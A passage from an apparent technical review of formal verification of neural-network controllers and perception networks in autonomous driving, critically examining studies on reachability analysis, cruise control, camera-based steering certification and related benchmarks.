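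*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) also settles for a probabilistic guarantee to handle segmentation networks with many inputs and outputs. Under this guarantee, the labels may still change on a small share of the permitted variations of an image.

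## Evidence that driving networks have been verified: planning and control

Many planning and control networks take measured quantities as input instead of images, so a verifier can check a whole class of traffic situations, such as "there is a car on the left", in one query. Researchers have proved properties of such networks since at least 2017, but the networks are small, and the verifiers also refuted many of the properties they checked.

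### A highway motion predictor

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, studied a network that proposes a car's next movement on a highway. (Chih-Hong Cheng later led the Audi study.) Its 84 inputs describe the car's speed, the nearest vehicles in each direction and the road. It outputs a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration. The team wanted to prove that the mean of this distribution never has a large leftward velocity when there is a vehicle on the left.

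They encoded the network as a mixed-integer program and used a solver to search for the largest leftward velocity in any such situation. The paper does not name the activation function, but the encoding suits piecewise linear functions such as ReLU. They trained all the networks on the same data.

| Network (layers × neurons) | Largest velocity to the left | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
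| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | Not found, but proved never to exceed 3 m/s | 3.1 hours |

A car that crosses a 3.5-metre-wide lane in five seconds moves sideways at 0.7 m/s on average. At 2.11 m/s, it would cross in less than two seconds. The team had checked that the training data contained no such manoeuvres, but some of the networks still output them. The limit of 3 m/s proved for the largest network gives little protection to a vehicle alongside.

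The result is a genuine proof about a planning network, but an open-loop one.

### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car down behind slower traffic. Carmakers build it from conventional control rules. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues trained ReLU networks to imitate such a controller. The networks have 30, 70 or 90 hidden neurons. They take in the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance to it, and output an acceleration.

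The team used NEVER2, which can compute the exact output set of a small ReLU network and comes from the research group behind the earlier tool NEVER. The first property was that acceleration always stays between −3 and 1 m/s² for speeds up to 50 m/s and distances up to 150 metres. NEVER2 proved it for all three networks in less than a minute each.

The other two properties require that the network never accelerate when the car ahead is too close and never brake when that car is far enough away. The exact analysis refuted both properties for all three networks. The team then added a tolerance of 20 metres around the distance that separates "too close" from "far enough". With this tolerance, the rule against accelerating held for the network with 70 neurons, and the rule against braking held for the one with 30. The other four combinations of network and property still failed.

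These properties are strict. Where the limit is zero, even an acceleration of 0.001 m/s² counts as a violation, and a network trained on examples only approximates the original function. The printed properties also use the relative speed to calculate the safe distance, although the paper defines that distance using the car's own speed. If two cars travel at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart, with a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a margin of 5 metres, the definition requires 50 metres between them. The printed formula requires only 5, so it would treat 30 metres as safe and forbid braking. The error may be only in the printed text. If it isn't, the results for these two properties concern the wrong distance.

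Demarchi and colleagues classify adaptive cruise control as a Level 1 function, so a driver must keep watching the road even if the network satisfies every property.

### Predicting whether a driver will take over

At Level 3, the system may have to ask the driver to take back control. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) presents a network that uses biometric and vehicle data to predict whether the driver will respond to such a request, how quickly, and how well they will then drive. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu give guidance based on their formal analysis of this predictor using Marabou, a verifier that grew out of Reluplex.

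The guidance describes how to find the smallest change, to all the measurements or to only one, that alters a prediction. A narrower check rules out one error, such as labelling a fast driver as slow. The reverse error matters more for safety, because a system that classified a slow driver as fast might issue its request too late.

Grese and Pasareanu also group recorded examples that have the same label and verify a region around the centre of each group. These regions should be larger than regions around single examples. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, were still developing the part of their system that would use these regions in the car. The system would assume that the driver was less attentive if the sensor data fell outside every verified region.

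The guidance is evidence that researchers applied a verifier to the predictor, but it gives no network size or numerical results, so it doesn't establish how much they proved. The predictor models the driver and has no part in steering or braking. Its developers trained and assessed it with data from a simple driving simulator.

### How errors grow in closed-loop reachability

These properties each limit a single output. Closed-loop reachability analysis follows the car's motion. In each round, the verifier bounds the network's commands, then the states the car could reach next. Each round adds some error, which enlarges the set of states from which the next round starts. Suppose a car starts at most 1 metre from the lane centre, and its network moves it halfway back at each step. If x is the offset, the command is u = −0.5x and the next offset is x + u. After five steps, the car is at most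 about 3 centimetres from the centre.

A verifier that keeps only intervals gets a very different result, because it doesn't track that the network steers left only when the car is on the right. For x between −1 and 1, it computes that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two intervals puts the next offset between −1.5 and 1.5. The interval grows by half at every step, and after five steps it runs from −7.6 to 7.6 metres.

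The remedy is to bound the command as a function of the state. If the verifier establishes that u = −0.5x + e, with an error e of at most 0.05, the next offset is 0.5x + e, which is at most 0.55 metres. The bound falls to 0.325 metres at the following step and approaches 0.1 metres as the steps continue. Taylor models, which many tools use, extend this idea by enclosing a function in a polynomial plus a small error interval. Splitting the starting set into pieces also reduces the error, but the verifier must repeat the analysis for each piece.

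### A laser-guided robot with a fixed heading

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) avoided most of this error by keeping the entire loop piecewise linear. Their robot measures the distance to walls and obstacles with a laser scanner, and a ReLU network turns the measurements into commands. They assume that the robot's heading never changes and its motion follows linear equations. With the heading fixed, they can divide the floor into regions where each laser beam always hits the same wall, so the processed measurements are linear in the robot's position within each region.

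A solver can therefore decide whether the robot could move from one region to another in a single step. The method first marks every region that contains an obstacle as unsafe, then repeatedly marks every region from which the robot could enter an unsafe one, until it finds no more. A robot that starts in any remaining region stays safe indefinitely, although the method may also exclude some safe starting positions.

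Dividing the floor into 142,487 regions took 87 seconds with 298 laser beams and 12 obstacle corners. Listing the network's possible combinations of active and inactive neurons in one region took much longer, at 2.4 hours for a network with 702 neurons and one hidden layer and 3.5 hours for one with only 62 neurons but three hidden layers. In another test, on a network with 32 neurons, only 11 of the 4.3 billion combinations were possible.

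ReLU has a clear advantage here because a sigmoid would have made the loop nonlinear. But the fixed heading suits a drone better than a car, which has to turn to follow a bend. The experiments also timed the separate steps in simulation, without a real vehicle.

### A racing car and its real crashes

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified controllers for a car that turns corners. The car is one-tenth the size of a real one and drives at up to 2.4 m/s through a hallway with right-angled bends. Ten times a second, a network takes distances from a laser scanner and outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees in either direction. They checked that the car, starting anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide, stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to pass one corner.

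All the networks use tanh. Verisig, the verifier, accepted only smooth activations, which ruled out ReLU. Because the derivative of tanh(c) is 1 − tanh²(c), software for differential equations can calculate the activation the same way it calculates the car's motion.

The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. Verisig proved the property for seven of the 12 controllers that used 21 laser beams. For a controller with 41 beams, it split the starting range into 100 pieces and finished 98 of them. It could not verify either controller with 61 beams, but the full scanner has 1,081. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time, so the activation function was not the main obstacle for this car. Most of the remaining time went into computing the car's motion and the laser measurements, since a small change in heading can make a beam hit a different wall.

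The team then drove the real car ten times with each of the 12 controllers in two versions of the hallway, one with most of the reflective surfaces covered and one unchanged. They had trained the controllers with two reinforcement learning methods, DDPG and TD3.

| Controllers | Number | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, unchanged hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, property proved | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
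| DDPG, not proved | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, property proved | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not proved | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the covered hallway, verified controllers completed 64 of 70 runs (91%) and unverified ones completed 45 of 50 (90%). Ivanov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour there. In the unchanged hallway, the two verified DDPG controllers crashed in 18 of 20 runs.

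The proofs assume that every beam returns the true distance to a wall, so the crashes do not contradict them. When a surface reflects a beam away, the scanner registers open space. Simulating this near the corner produced similar crashes, but the team could not train a controller that handled missing beams.

How easily Verisig proved the property may be more informative than whether it did. For the five TD3 controllers, it was enough to split the starting range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide. The two DDPG controllers needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres, which suggests that their steering was more sensitive to small changes. But with so few controllers, the training method could explain the whole difference.

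### Adding statistical bounds on perception error

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) measures the perception network's error and uses the result in a reachability proof, because no formula covers every reflection in a real hallway. The measurement relies on a statistical method called conformal prediction. In the simplest form of this method, an engineer runs the system 1,000 times, records the largest perception error in each run and sorts these errors. If a new run takes place under the same conditions, its largest error has at least a 95 per cent probability of staying below the 951st smallest value.

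Reachability analysis then allows for every error up to this bound at each step. A single bound for the whole route would be too loose, because most of the error occurs near the corner. Geng and colleagues divide the hallway into regions, each with its own bound, and require the probabilities of exceeding these bounds to total at most 5 per cent.

They applied the method to a simulated car of the same type as the one in Ivanov's study. A convolutional network and a filter estimate the car's heading and its distance from a reference path. A fixed rule, rather than a learned controller, then steers fully to one side or the other. Over 50 steps, or five seconds, the best version of the method proved with 95 per cent confidence that the car stays at least 21.1 centimetres from the walls. An earlier method, with a separate error bound for each time step, gave 20.0 centimetres.

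The computation took 211 hours, mainly because the two steering commands create a growing number of possible paths. Merging similar paths saves time but loosens the bounds. In one version, lowering the maximum from 300 paths to 25 cut the time from 213 hours to 49, but also reduced the proved distance from 21 centimetres to 9.

The error bounds come from simulated runs, so they do not cover reflections that the simulator leaves out. At 95 per cent confidence, the car may also leave the computed set in one run out of 20. Reducing that probability to one in a million with conformal prediction would require at least 999,999 runs, even with only one bound.

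### The 2026 ARCH competition

An annual competition at the ARCH workshop tests tools for closed-loop verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results for neural-network controllers, which cover four tools and 12 benchmarks. Two benchmarks, an adaptive cruise control and a "unicycle" model of a car, involve road vehicles. Most of the others involve machines such as aircraft, spacecraft and pendulums.

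The table shows the two road-vehicle benchmarks and four others with smooth activations.

| Benchmark | Controller | Period | Tools that proved the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons, activation not stated | 5 s | All four |
| Unicycle model of a car | 1 layer of 500 neurons, activation not stated | 10 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 layers of 20 neurons, sigmoid | 5 s | All four |
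| Attitude of a rigid body | 3 layers of 64 neurons, sigmoid | 3 s | At least three |
| Quadrotor | 3 layers of 64 neurons, sigmoid | 5 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 neurons, tanh | 40 s | None |

In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead starts to brake gently, at about 2 m/s². The network-controlled car behind it must keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times its own speed in m/s. All four tools took less than four seconds to prove that it does, although the immrax proof is for a network that updates its command continuously instead of ten times a second.

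The test is easy to pass because the cars start at least 79 metres apart and the required distance is about 52 metres. According to the benchmark's equations, a car that held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind after five seconds. The proof therefore shows that the network does nothing dangerous in this situation, but not that it brakes when it needs to.

In the unicycle benchmark, the car has to reach a small target area after ten seconds. It starts within a square only 5 centimetres wide, with its heading and speed known almost exactly. JuliaReach split this starting set into 21 pieces to make the bounds tight enough.

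The sigmoid results and the tanh racing car are evidence that researchers can verify networks that don't use ReLU. Taylor models work naturally with functions that have derivatives, so they suit smooth activations better than ReLU, which has no derivative at zero. JuliaReach verified the cart's sigmoid controller in 0.15 seconds without splitting the starting set. For a ReLU controller of the same cart, it needed 240 pieces and 66 seconds. The ReLU test covered a different property over 20 seconds instead of five, so the times are not a fair comparison of the activations, but they show that ReLU doesn't guarantee an easy proof.

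Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on the spacecraft docking benchmark mainly to its nonlinear safety condition, not to tanh. They note that every controller in the competition has fewer than 1,000 neurons and at most five hidden layers. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved almost exactly the same ones.

### Proofs without a time limit

A reachability proof usually covers only a few seconds of driving. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) gave a proof with no time limit for a car following another in a single lane. They used an invariant, a set of states that the car cannot leave as long as it obeys certain rules. Their set contains every state in which the car could still stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as possible.

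A car with speed v and braking deceleration b stops after v²/(2b) metres. Suppose two cars, each 5 metres long, are travelling at 30 m/s. The car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and stops after 56 metres, while the one behind can rely on only 5 m/s² and stops after 90 metres. To avoid a collision, their front bumpers must be at least 39 metres apart when they start braking. If the rear car's controller acts once a second, it can hold its speed only when the distance is at least 69 metres, and must otherwise brake, because the car travels another 30 metres before the controller can react. It can accelerate at 5 m/s² for that second only when the distance is at least 104 metres.

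The team used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, to prove that a car obeying such rules never hits the one ahead, however long the trip. To verify a network, they then only had to check whether it ever breaks the rules in a state within the invariant. This is an open-loop query, but a proof would guarantee closed-loop safety indefinitely. Since the rules contain squared speeds, which most network verifiers cannot handle, the team used their own tool, NCubeV.

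The networks choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating. They came from a highway simulator that the organisers of a verification challenge supplied. In the agents provided with the simulator, the "brake" action only lowered a target speed. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s and braking lowered its target from 20 m/s to 15 m/s, the car would still speed up. The team therefore trained a new network that controlled acceleration directly.

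This network failed verification, with NCubeV finding 14,917 regions of counterexamples in 3.6 hours. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic. The cars in that traffic rarely brake hard, so the network had not learned to handle it. In a separate test with 1,000 safe starting states, the network crashed 996 times when the car ahead made an emergency stop. A monitor that replaced unsafe actions with braking prevented all of these crashes, though it did not verify the network.

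Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and included more emergency stops in its training. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with hard braking ahead. NCubeV still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic.

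## Evidence that driving networks have been verified: from camera to steering

To verify a network that steers using camera images, researchers first need a set of images that a verifier can handle and that a camera on a road could plausibly record. Several groups have defined such a set by weather, light or camera position and proved properties of networks that turn images directly into driving commands. All of these proofs are for simulated vehicles.

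### Four networks built to be verified

The most detailed study of a road car is *Testing Between the Test Cases*, in which Menuka Ghalan, Charles Rodgers and Zachary Asher of Western Michigan University verified four steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulated car, a Tesla Model 3, drives at a constant 8.94 m/s (20 mph). Each network receives images from one front camera and sets the steering five times a second. The two routes are a highway loop and a 2.3-kilometre lap of an urban arterial road with tighter bends. On the urban route, a rule-based controller takes over at two intersections, which the team left out of the results.

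For each road, the team trained one network only on clear-weather images and another on images that also included fog, night and low sun. A network small enough to verify is hard to train well, so the team first trained a larger "teacher" network of about 107,000 ReLUs to imitate the rule-based controller. Whenever the teacher strayed from the lane, the controller supplied the correct steering for that position, and the team added the example to the training data. The team then trained smaller "student" networks to copy the teacher, corrected them in the same way, and verified only the students.

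The two highway students have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The arterial students, which needed larger images to hold their lane, have 50,944 and 101,888. The largest student has almost as many ReLUs as the teacher, so distillation produced much smaller networks only for the highway.

All four networks use only ReLU activations. CROWN, the bound-propagation method the team used, also accepts smooth activations, so the verifier did not require ReLU. Deeper networks with the same number of neurons gave bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide, so the team added neurons to the existing layers rather than adding layers.

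### Blending a clear image with a degraded one

At each of many camera positions along the road, which the paper calls poses, the simulator rendered one image in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. The verified set contains every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_cond − x_clear),  with s between 0 and 1.

A pixel with brightness 0.8 in the clear image and 0.2 in the night image has brightness 0.5 at s = 0.5. Every other pixel also depends only on s, so the verifier has one unknown instead of thousands. The set also includes large changes that local robustness benchmarks leave out, such as the full shift from day to night.

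However, only the two end images are rendered, and a blend of them can differ from an image of milder weather. In the standard model of fog, each metre removes a fixed share of the remaining light. If full fog lets through 1 per cent of the light from a distant lane marking, fog of half the density lets through 10 per cent. A half-and-half blend keeps about 50 per cent, because half of it comes from the clear image. The difference almost disappears close to the car. If full fog lets through 90 per cent of the light there, half-density fog and the blend both keep about 95 per cent.

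The team had first tried to calculate fog with a formula of this kind. The calculated images matched the simulator's fog images fairly well, but they changed the network's steering far more than the rendered fog did. Two images that look alike can therefore produce different steering, and this could also be true of a blended image and an image of real intermediate fog. The paper reports no comparison between the blends and images rendered at intermediate strengths.

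Other conditions did not fit the method. The simulator draws rain partly at random, so two rendered images cannot represent it. Real photographs of the same road in clear and bad weather come from separate drives, so they also differ in camera position and scene.

### Bounding the steering at every strength

At each pose, the team cut the range of s into 16 equal pieces and used CROWN to bound the network's steering on each piece. With only four pieces, the bounds were looser, and one was 1.07 times the tolerance. A more elaborate version of CROWN took much longer but barely tightened the bounds, because the set has only one dimension.

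The team then subtracted the steering that the same network outputs for the clear image. The result is the deviation caused by the weather or the light, excluding any error the network already makes in clear conditions. The team averaged these deviations over all poses on the lap and called a network certified if the average could not exceed a fixed tolerance in either direction. "Certified" refers only to this calculation, not to approval by an authority.

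Each pose may have a different strength. The arterial road has 133 poses, so ten strengths at each would give 10¹³³ combinations, which is too many to drive, as the paper says. Each pose adds its own term to the average, so the worst combination uses the worst strength at every pose. Running the network on ten blends per pose, or 1,330 images, would find it, although the paper also calls the combinations impossible to sample. The bound's advantage is that it also covers strengths between the ten tested. It needs 133 × 16 = 2,128 small calculations for each condition, which take a few minutes on one graphics processor.

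### From a lane margin to a steering tolerance

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, including its mirrors. A centred car therefore has a margin of (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres on each side.

The tolerance is the constant steering error that would use up this margin in a given time T. If v is the speed, L the distance between the axles and Δδ the steering error in radians, the car turns away from its lane at a rate of vΔδ/L. After t seconds its heading is wrong by vΔδt/L, and its sideways speed is v times that angle. Adding up the sideways motion over T seconds gives a displacement of

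y = v²T²Δδ/(2L).

The axles are 3.005 metres apart, and the team set T to 1.85 seconds. Setting y to 0.668 metres gives

Δδ = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668)/(8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians,

or 0.84 degrees. The network expresses steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

The length, width and speed are measurements or settings, but T is an assumption, and the tolerance depends on its square. If T were 1.5 seconds instead of 1.85, the tolerance would rise from 0.0120 to 0.0183. The team chose 1.85 seconds based on the steering bias at which laps on the highway began to fail, then used the same value on the arterial road.

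### What the verifier and the simulator found

The team drove three laps for each combination of network and condition. The distance in the table is the furthest the car's centre strayed from the centre of the lane, converted from feet. The limit is 0.67 metres.

| Road and training | Condition | Driving | Furthest from centre | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Clear | Kept lane | 0.28 m | Certified, but vacuous |
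| | Fog | Kept lane | 0.40 m | Certified |
| | Night | Left lane | – | Not certified |
| | Low sun | Left lane | – | Not certified |
| Highway, mixed | Clear | Kept lane | 0.12 m | Certified, but vacuous |
| | Fog | Kept lane | 0.11 m | Certified |
| | Night | Kept lane | 0.26 m | Certified |
| | Low sun | Kept lane | 0.16 m | Certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Clear | Kept lane | 0.42 m | Certified, but vacuous |
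| | Fog | Left lane | – | Not certified |
| | Night | Left lane | – | Not certified |
| | Low sun | Left lane | – | Not certified |
| Arterial, mixed | Clear | Kept lane | 0.40 m | Certified, but vacuous |
| | Fog | Kept lane | 0.59 m | Not certified |
| | Night | Kept lane | 0.30 m | Not certified |
| | Low sun | Kept lane | 0.67 m | Certified |

The four certificates for clear conditions are uninformative. They compare the network's steering on the clear image with itself, so the deviation is zero for any network, however badly it drives. In the remaining 12 cases, the verifier's result agrees with the driving result ten times. The verifier certified five of these 12 cases, and the car kept its lane in all five.

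### How much the highway agreement shows

All six informative verdicts on the highway match the driving, but the team had fitted the time horizon to laps on the same road. The car kept its lane in four of the six cases and left it in the other two. If the two failures have the two largest bounds, some tolerance will always separate them from the other four. Bounds unrelated to driving would rank the two failures highest one time in 15. The agreement is therefore some evidence that the bound tracks real performance, but much weaker evidence than six independent predictions would have been.

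The gap between the two groups is wide. Varying the horizon by a factor of 1.7 changes the tolerance by a factor of 2.9, but the highway verdicts stay the same.

The team also chose the lap average while working on the highway tests. An earlier version, which used the worst single image, rejected networks that drove cleanly and ranked two cases in the wrong order. No change of tolerance could have corrected that order. Replacing this version was reasonable, but the highway results therefore helped to shape the criterion they were supposed to test.

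The simple rule that a network keeps its lane only in conditions it was trained on does about as well as the verifier. It is right in 11 of the 12 informative cases, and wrong only about the clear-trained network in highway fog, which the verifier certified. The comparison slightly disadvantages the verifier, because the team verified the mixed-trained networks only after they had held their lane in all four conditions, and because a missing certificate is not strictly a prediction of failure. Still, the agreement in the table gives little reason to trust the bound over the simple rule.

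### Clean laps without a certificate

The arterial road is a better test because the team used the same time horizon as on the highway. In two cases there, fog and night, the network trained on mixed data drove cleanly but received no certificate.

The team found actual combinations of strengths at which the network's average deviation reached 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so any sound verifier would have had to reject both cases, however tight its bounds. In these combinations, the strength varies from pose to pose and is chosen each time to push the steering the same way. The simulator applies one strength to the whole road, and no single strength exceeded the tolerance in either case. Real fog does come in patches, but they are very unlikely to line up so that they all push a particular network's steering the same way.

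The certification results also don't match how closely the car kept to the lane centre. At night, the mixed-trained network stayed within 0.30 metres of the centre, closer than in clear weather, but got no certificate. In low sun it got a certificate even though the car strayed by 0.67 metres, which used up the entire margin.

These networks had little margin. The team trained 16 more mixed-trained networks for the arterial road and drove them for 83 laps against a stricter limit. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it. Even the teacher used 70 to 77 per cent of the margin in fog.

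### The failures that the bias does not explain

The clear-trained network left its lane on every arterial lap in fog and in low sun, and the verifier certified neither case. These results agree less than they appear to, because the car drove with each condition at full strength. At that strength the computed bias was only 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have certified both.

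*Testing Between the Test Cases* attributes this to a larger bias at strengths between those tested. In fog, the bias peaks at s = 0.41, at 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, it peaks at s = 0.60, at 1.87 times the tolerance.

This cannot explain the laps, because the simulator applied fog and low sun at full strength along the whole road, and the car never encountered a blend at 0.41 or 0.60. The network may well have a real weakness at these intermediate strengths, but the team has not yet driven the car at them, and the fog result exceeds the tolerance by only 1 per cent.

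The laps are instead evidence against the criterion. Twice, the car left its lane even though the average deviation was within tolerance at the strength the car actually encountered. A third such case may have occurred on the highway. The car with the clear-trained network also left its lane there in low sun, but the team had to vary the strength along the road to exceed the tolerance, which suggests that the bias at full strength was within it.

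Averaging over the whole lap is a likely cause. The tolerance is for an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, during which the car travels 16.5 metres. The poses are about 14 metres apart, so such an error may show up at only one or two of the 133. If the network steered wrongly by ten times the tolerance at two neighbouring poses and perfectly everywhere else, the lap average would be 20/133, or 0.15 times the tolerance, and the network would be certified. But according to the team's formula, the car would use up its margin in about 0.6 seconds. Errors to the left in one bend and to the right in another would also cancel in the average, although the car would already have left its lane in the first bend.

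The tolerance also holds only if the car starts in the middle of the lane. Even in clear weather, the arterial network trained on clear-weather images let the car stray by up to 0.42 metres, which left 0.25 metres, or 37 per cent of the margin. Reducing the tolerance in proportion would make the fog case fail and put low sun almost exactly at the limit. Once the car has drifted, its camera also films the road from positions where the team captured no images, so the bound no longer applies to the network's input.

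The proof remains valid. It shows that a particular average of steering deviations stays within 0.0120 for every blend of the captured images. The assumption that a car within this bound will keep its lane is empirical, and it failed on the arterial road.

### Small changes to every pixel

*Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues, 2025) considers a much smaller set of images, those with changes too slight for a person to notice. Its framework searches for weaknesses in the network and gives probabilistic guarantees about the network's behaviour. Such a guarantee may not hold against an attacker who chooses the change deliberately, and it does not cover fog or nightfall.

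Proving such robustness is difficult even for a small robot car. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to verify a network for a car that follows a road made of Lego plates. The network takes a greyscale image of 112 × 112 pixels and outputs the coordinates of the centre of the track, from which the car calculates its motor commands. It has 234,136 parameters and uses ReLU and max pooling, with tanh only in the last layer. The property to be verified was that a small change to every pixel should move the predicted point only slightly.

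Most of the tools produced no result. Bukhari and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN would need modification because it was set up for classifiers, and this network outputs coordinates. Reluplex and another early verifier did not support the network's operations, a third tool stopped with an error, and a fourth was inconclusive. The researchers attribute these problems to the max pooling and tanh layers, since many tools support little besides ReLU. The single tanh layer at the end of an otherwise piecewise linear network may have been enough to rule out some verifiers. This gives engineers who want proofs a practical reason to stay with ReLU.

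NNV did compute bounds, but they were almost useless. When each pixel could change by 0.001 on the normalised scale, the bounds allowed the predicted point to be anywhere between columns 9 and 107 and rows 19 and 97. At 0.01, they allowed it to be anywhere in the image. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

The wide bounds may be due more to the method that computed them than to the network's sensitivity to small changes, which was the team's interpretation. The team also trained a second network with an added penalty for violating the property. When they searched for bad cases, this network violated the property much less often, but its bounds were practically the same.

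### Images drawn from eight numbers

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) presents a method called SEVIN, which replaces the 5,120 pixels of a grey road image with eight numbers. The numbers come from a trained autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each image into these numbers and a decoder redraws the image from them.

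The images come from a car that CARLA's autopilot drove around a single-lane track, and each is labeled with the autopilot's steering command. To describe "images that call for steering to the right", Parameshwaran and Wang take the eight-number codes of images with such commands, leave out those far from the average, form the smallest convex shape that contains the rest, and enlarge it slightly. The decoder turns each point in the shape into an image, the controller turns the image into a steering command, and α,β-CROWN checks the two networks as one.

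Cheng and colleagues described right-hand bends using features from near the end of Audi's network, so their proof covered only the last layers, whereas SEVIN's proof covers the whole controller.

Two of the five properties concern safety and require that the controller never steer right on images that call for left, or left on images that call for right. The other three require the steering command to stay within a narrower range, such as 0.1 to 0.4. Parameshwaran and Wang tested two controllers, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18. With unaltered images, both satisfied all five properties, and each proof took less than a second.

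They then retrained the autoencoder on images with altered brightness or motion blur, so that the shapes also covered these changes. They used two levels of each change for NvidiaNet and three for ResNet18, which made 50 queries.

| Controller | Change to the images | Properties proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NvidiaNet | Brightness 80–120% | 4 of 5 | Range 0.1 to 0.4 |
| NvidiaNet | Brightness 60–140% | 4 of 5 | Range 0.1 to 0.4 |
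| NvidiaNet | Blur of 1–2 pixels | 5 of 5 | – |
| NvidiaNet | Blur of 3–4 pixels | 4 of 5 | Range 0.1 to 0.4 |
| ResNet18 | Brightness 80–120% and 60–140% | 10 of 10 | – |
| ResNet18 | Brightness 50–150% | 3 of 5 | One safety property; range 0.1 to 0.4 |
| ResNet18 | Blur, all three levels | 15 of 15 | – |

The paper counts a property as violated whenever the verifier fails to prove it, so the five negative results do not necessarily come with counterexamples. The text reports failures of ResNet18 under the strongest blur, but the results list all five properties as satisfied.

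All the proofs are about images that the decoder can generate. To extend them to camera images, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the controller steers almost the same on an original image and on the decoder's reconstruction of it, and aim for a difference of about 1 per cent. Engineers can measure this difference on recorded images, but a low average on those does not bound the difference on new ones. The decoder may leave out an unfamiliar object on the road when it reconstructs the scene, and the proof would then apply to a road without that object.

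The paper is also inconsistent about how it selects the images. Most of the text groups them by the autopilot's command, but one formula groups them by the output of the controller being verified. If the experiments followed that formula, the property would be nearly circular, because it would require the controller to steer right on images similar to those on which it already steers right.

The paper's main theorem assumes that both networks use only ReLU, which makes their combination piecewise linear. However, the decoder described in the experiments ends in a sigmoid, which keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore does not cover the experimental results, though they may still be correct because α,β-CROWN can bound sigmoids.

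Parameshwaran and Wang report that verifying the pixels directly took 3 to 5 seconds per property, roughly ten times as long as SEVIN. The two methods cover different sets of images, because the direct method allows each pixel to vary separately. The timings therefore show how fast SEVIN is, but not that it is faster at verifying the same set of images.

### Every image from a region of camera positions

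A drifting car sees the road from new positions, and neither blended weather nor SEVIN's shapes cover those views. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues define the set of images by the camera's position and then follow the vehicle as it moves. Their main example is a simulated drone that follows a road. From each camera image, a network chooses left, straight or right, and the drone moves that way for a fraction of a second before taking the next image. They aim to prove that the drone reaches a target without a collision from any point in a starting region.

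The surroundings are an artificial 3D scene made of coloured triangles, so the team knows exactly what the camera would record from each point. A digital image has a limited number of pixels, and a tiny movement of the camera often changes none of them. The method divides the starting region into smaller regions, within each of which every camera position gives the same image, and runs the network once for each region. Because it doesn't analyse the network's internal calculations, it would work with any activation function. But the number of these regions grows quickly with the detail in the scene, and the basic method was practical only for scenes with around 100 triangles.

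*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, replaces the many separate images with one "interval image". This image gives each pixel a range of red, green and blue values that includes every colour the camera could record there from anywhere in the region.

Suppose a red triangle stands 10 metres away and a green one 20 metres away, against a white background. A pixel that falls on the red triangle from every camera position in the region stays red, because the green triangle is behind it. A pixel near the edge of the red triangle may show red, green or white, depending on where in the region the camera is, so its range must include all three.

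For each interval image, α,β-CROWN determines which of the three directions the network could choose. The method moves the region in each possible direction, computes a new interval image there and repeats this until every path reaches the target. If a path hits an object, the method divides the region into smaller parts to check whether the drone could really take that path. This is closed-loop reachability analysis with a real but simple model of the camera. Habeeb and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete for their model of the drone, camera and scene.

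They tested it with the drone and a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line. The method proved safety in 21 of 28 combinations of scene and starting region and found real collisions in the other seven. The table shows four of the safe cases. Its last column gives the number of directions the verifier ruled out, from a total of three per interval image.

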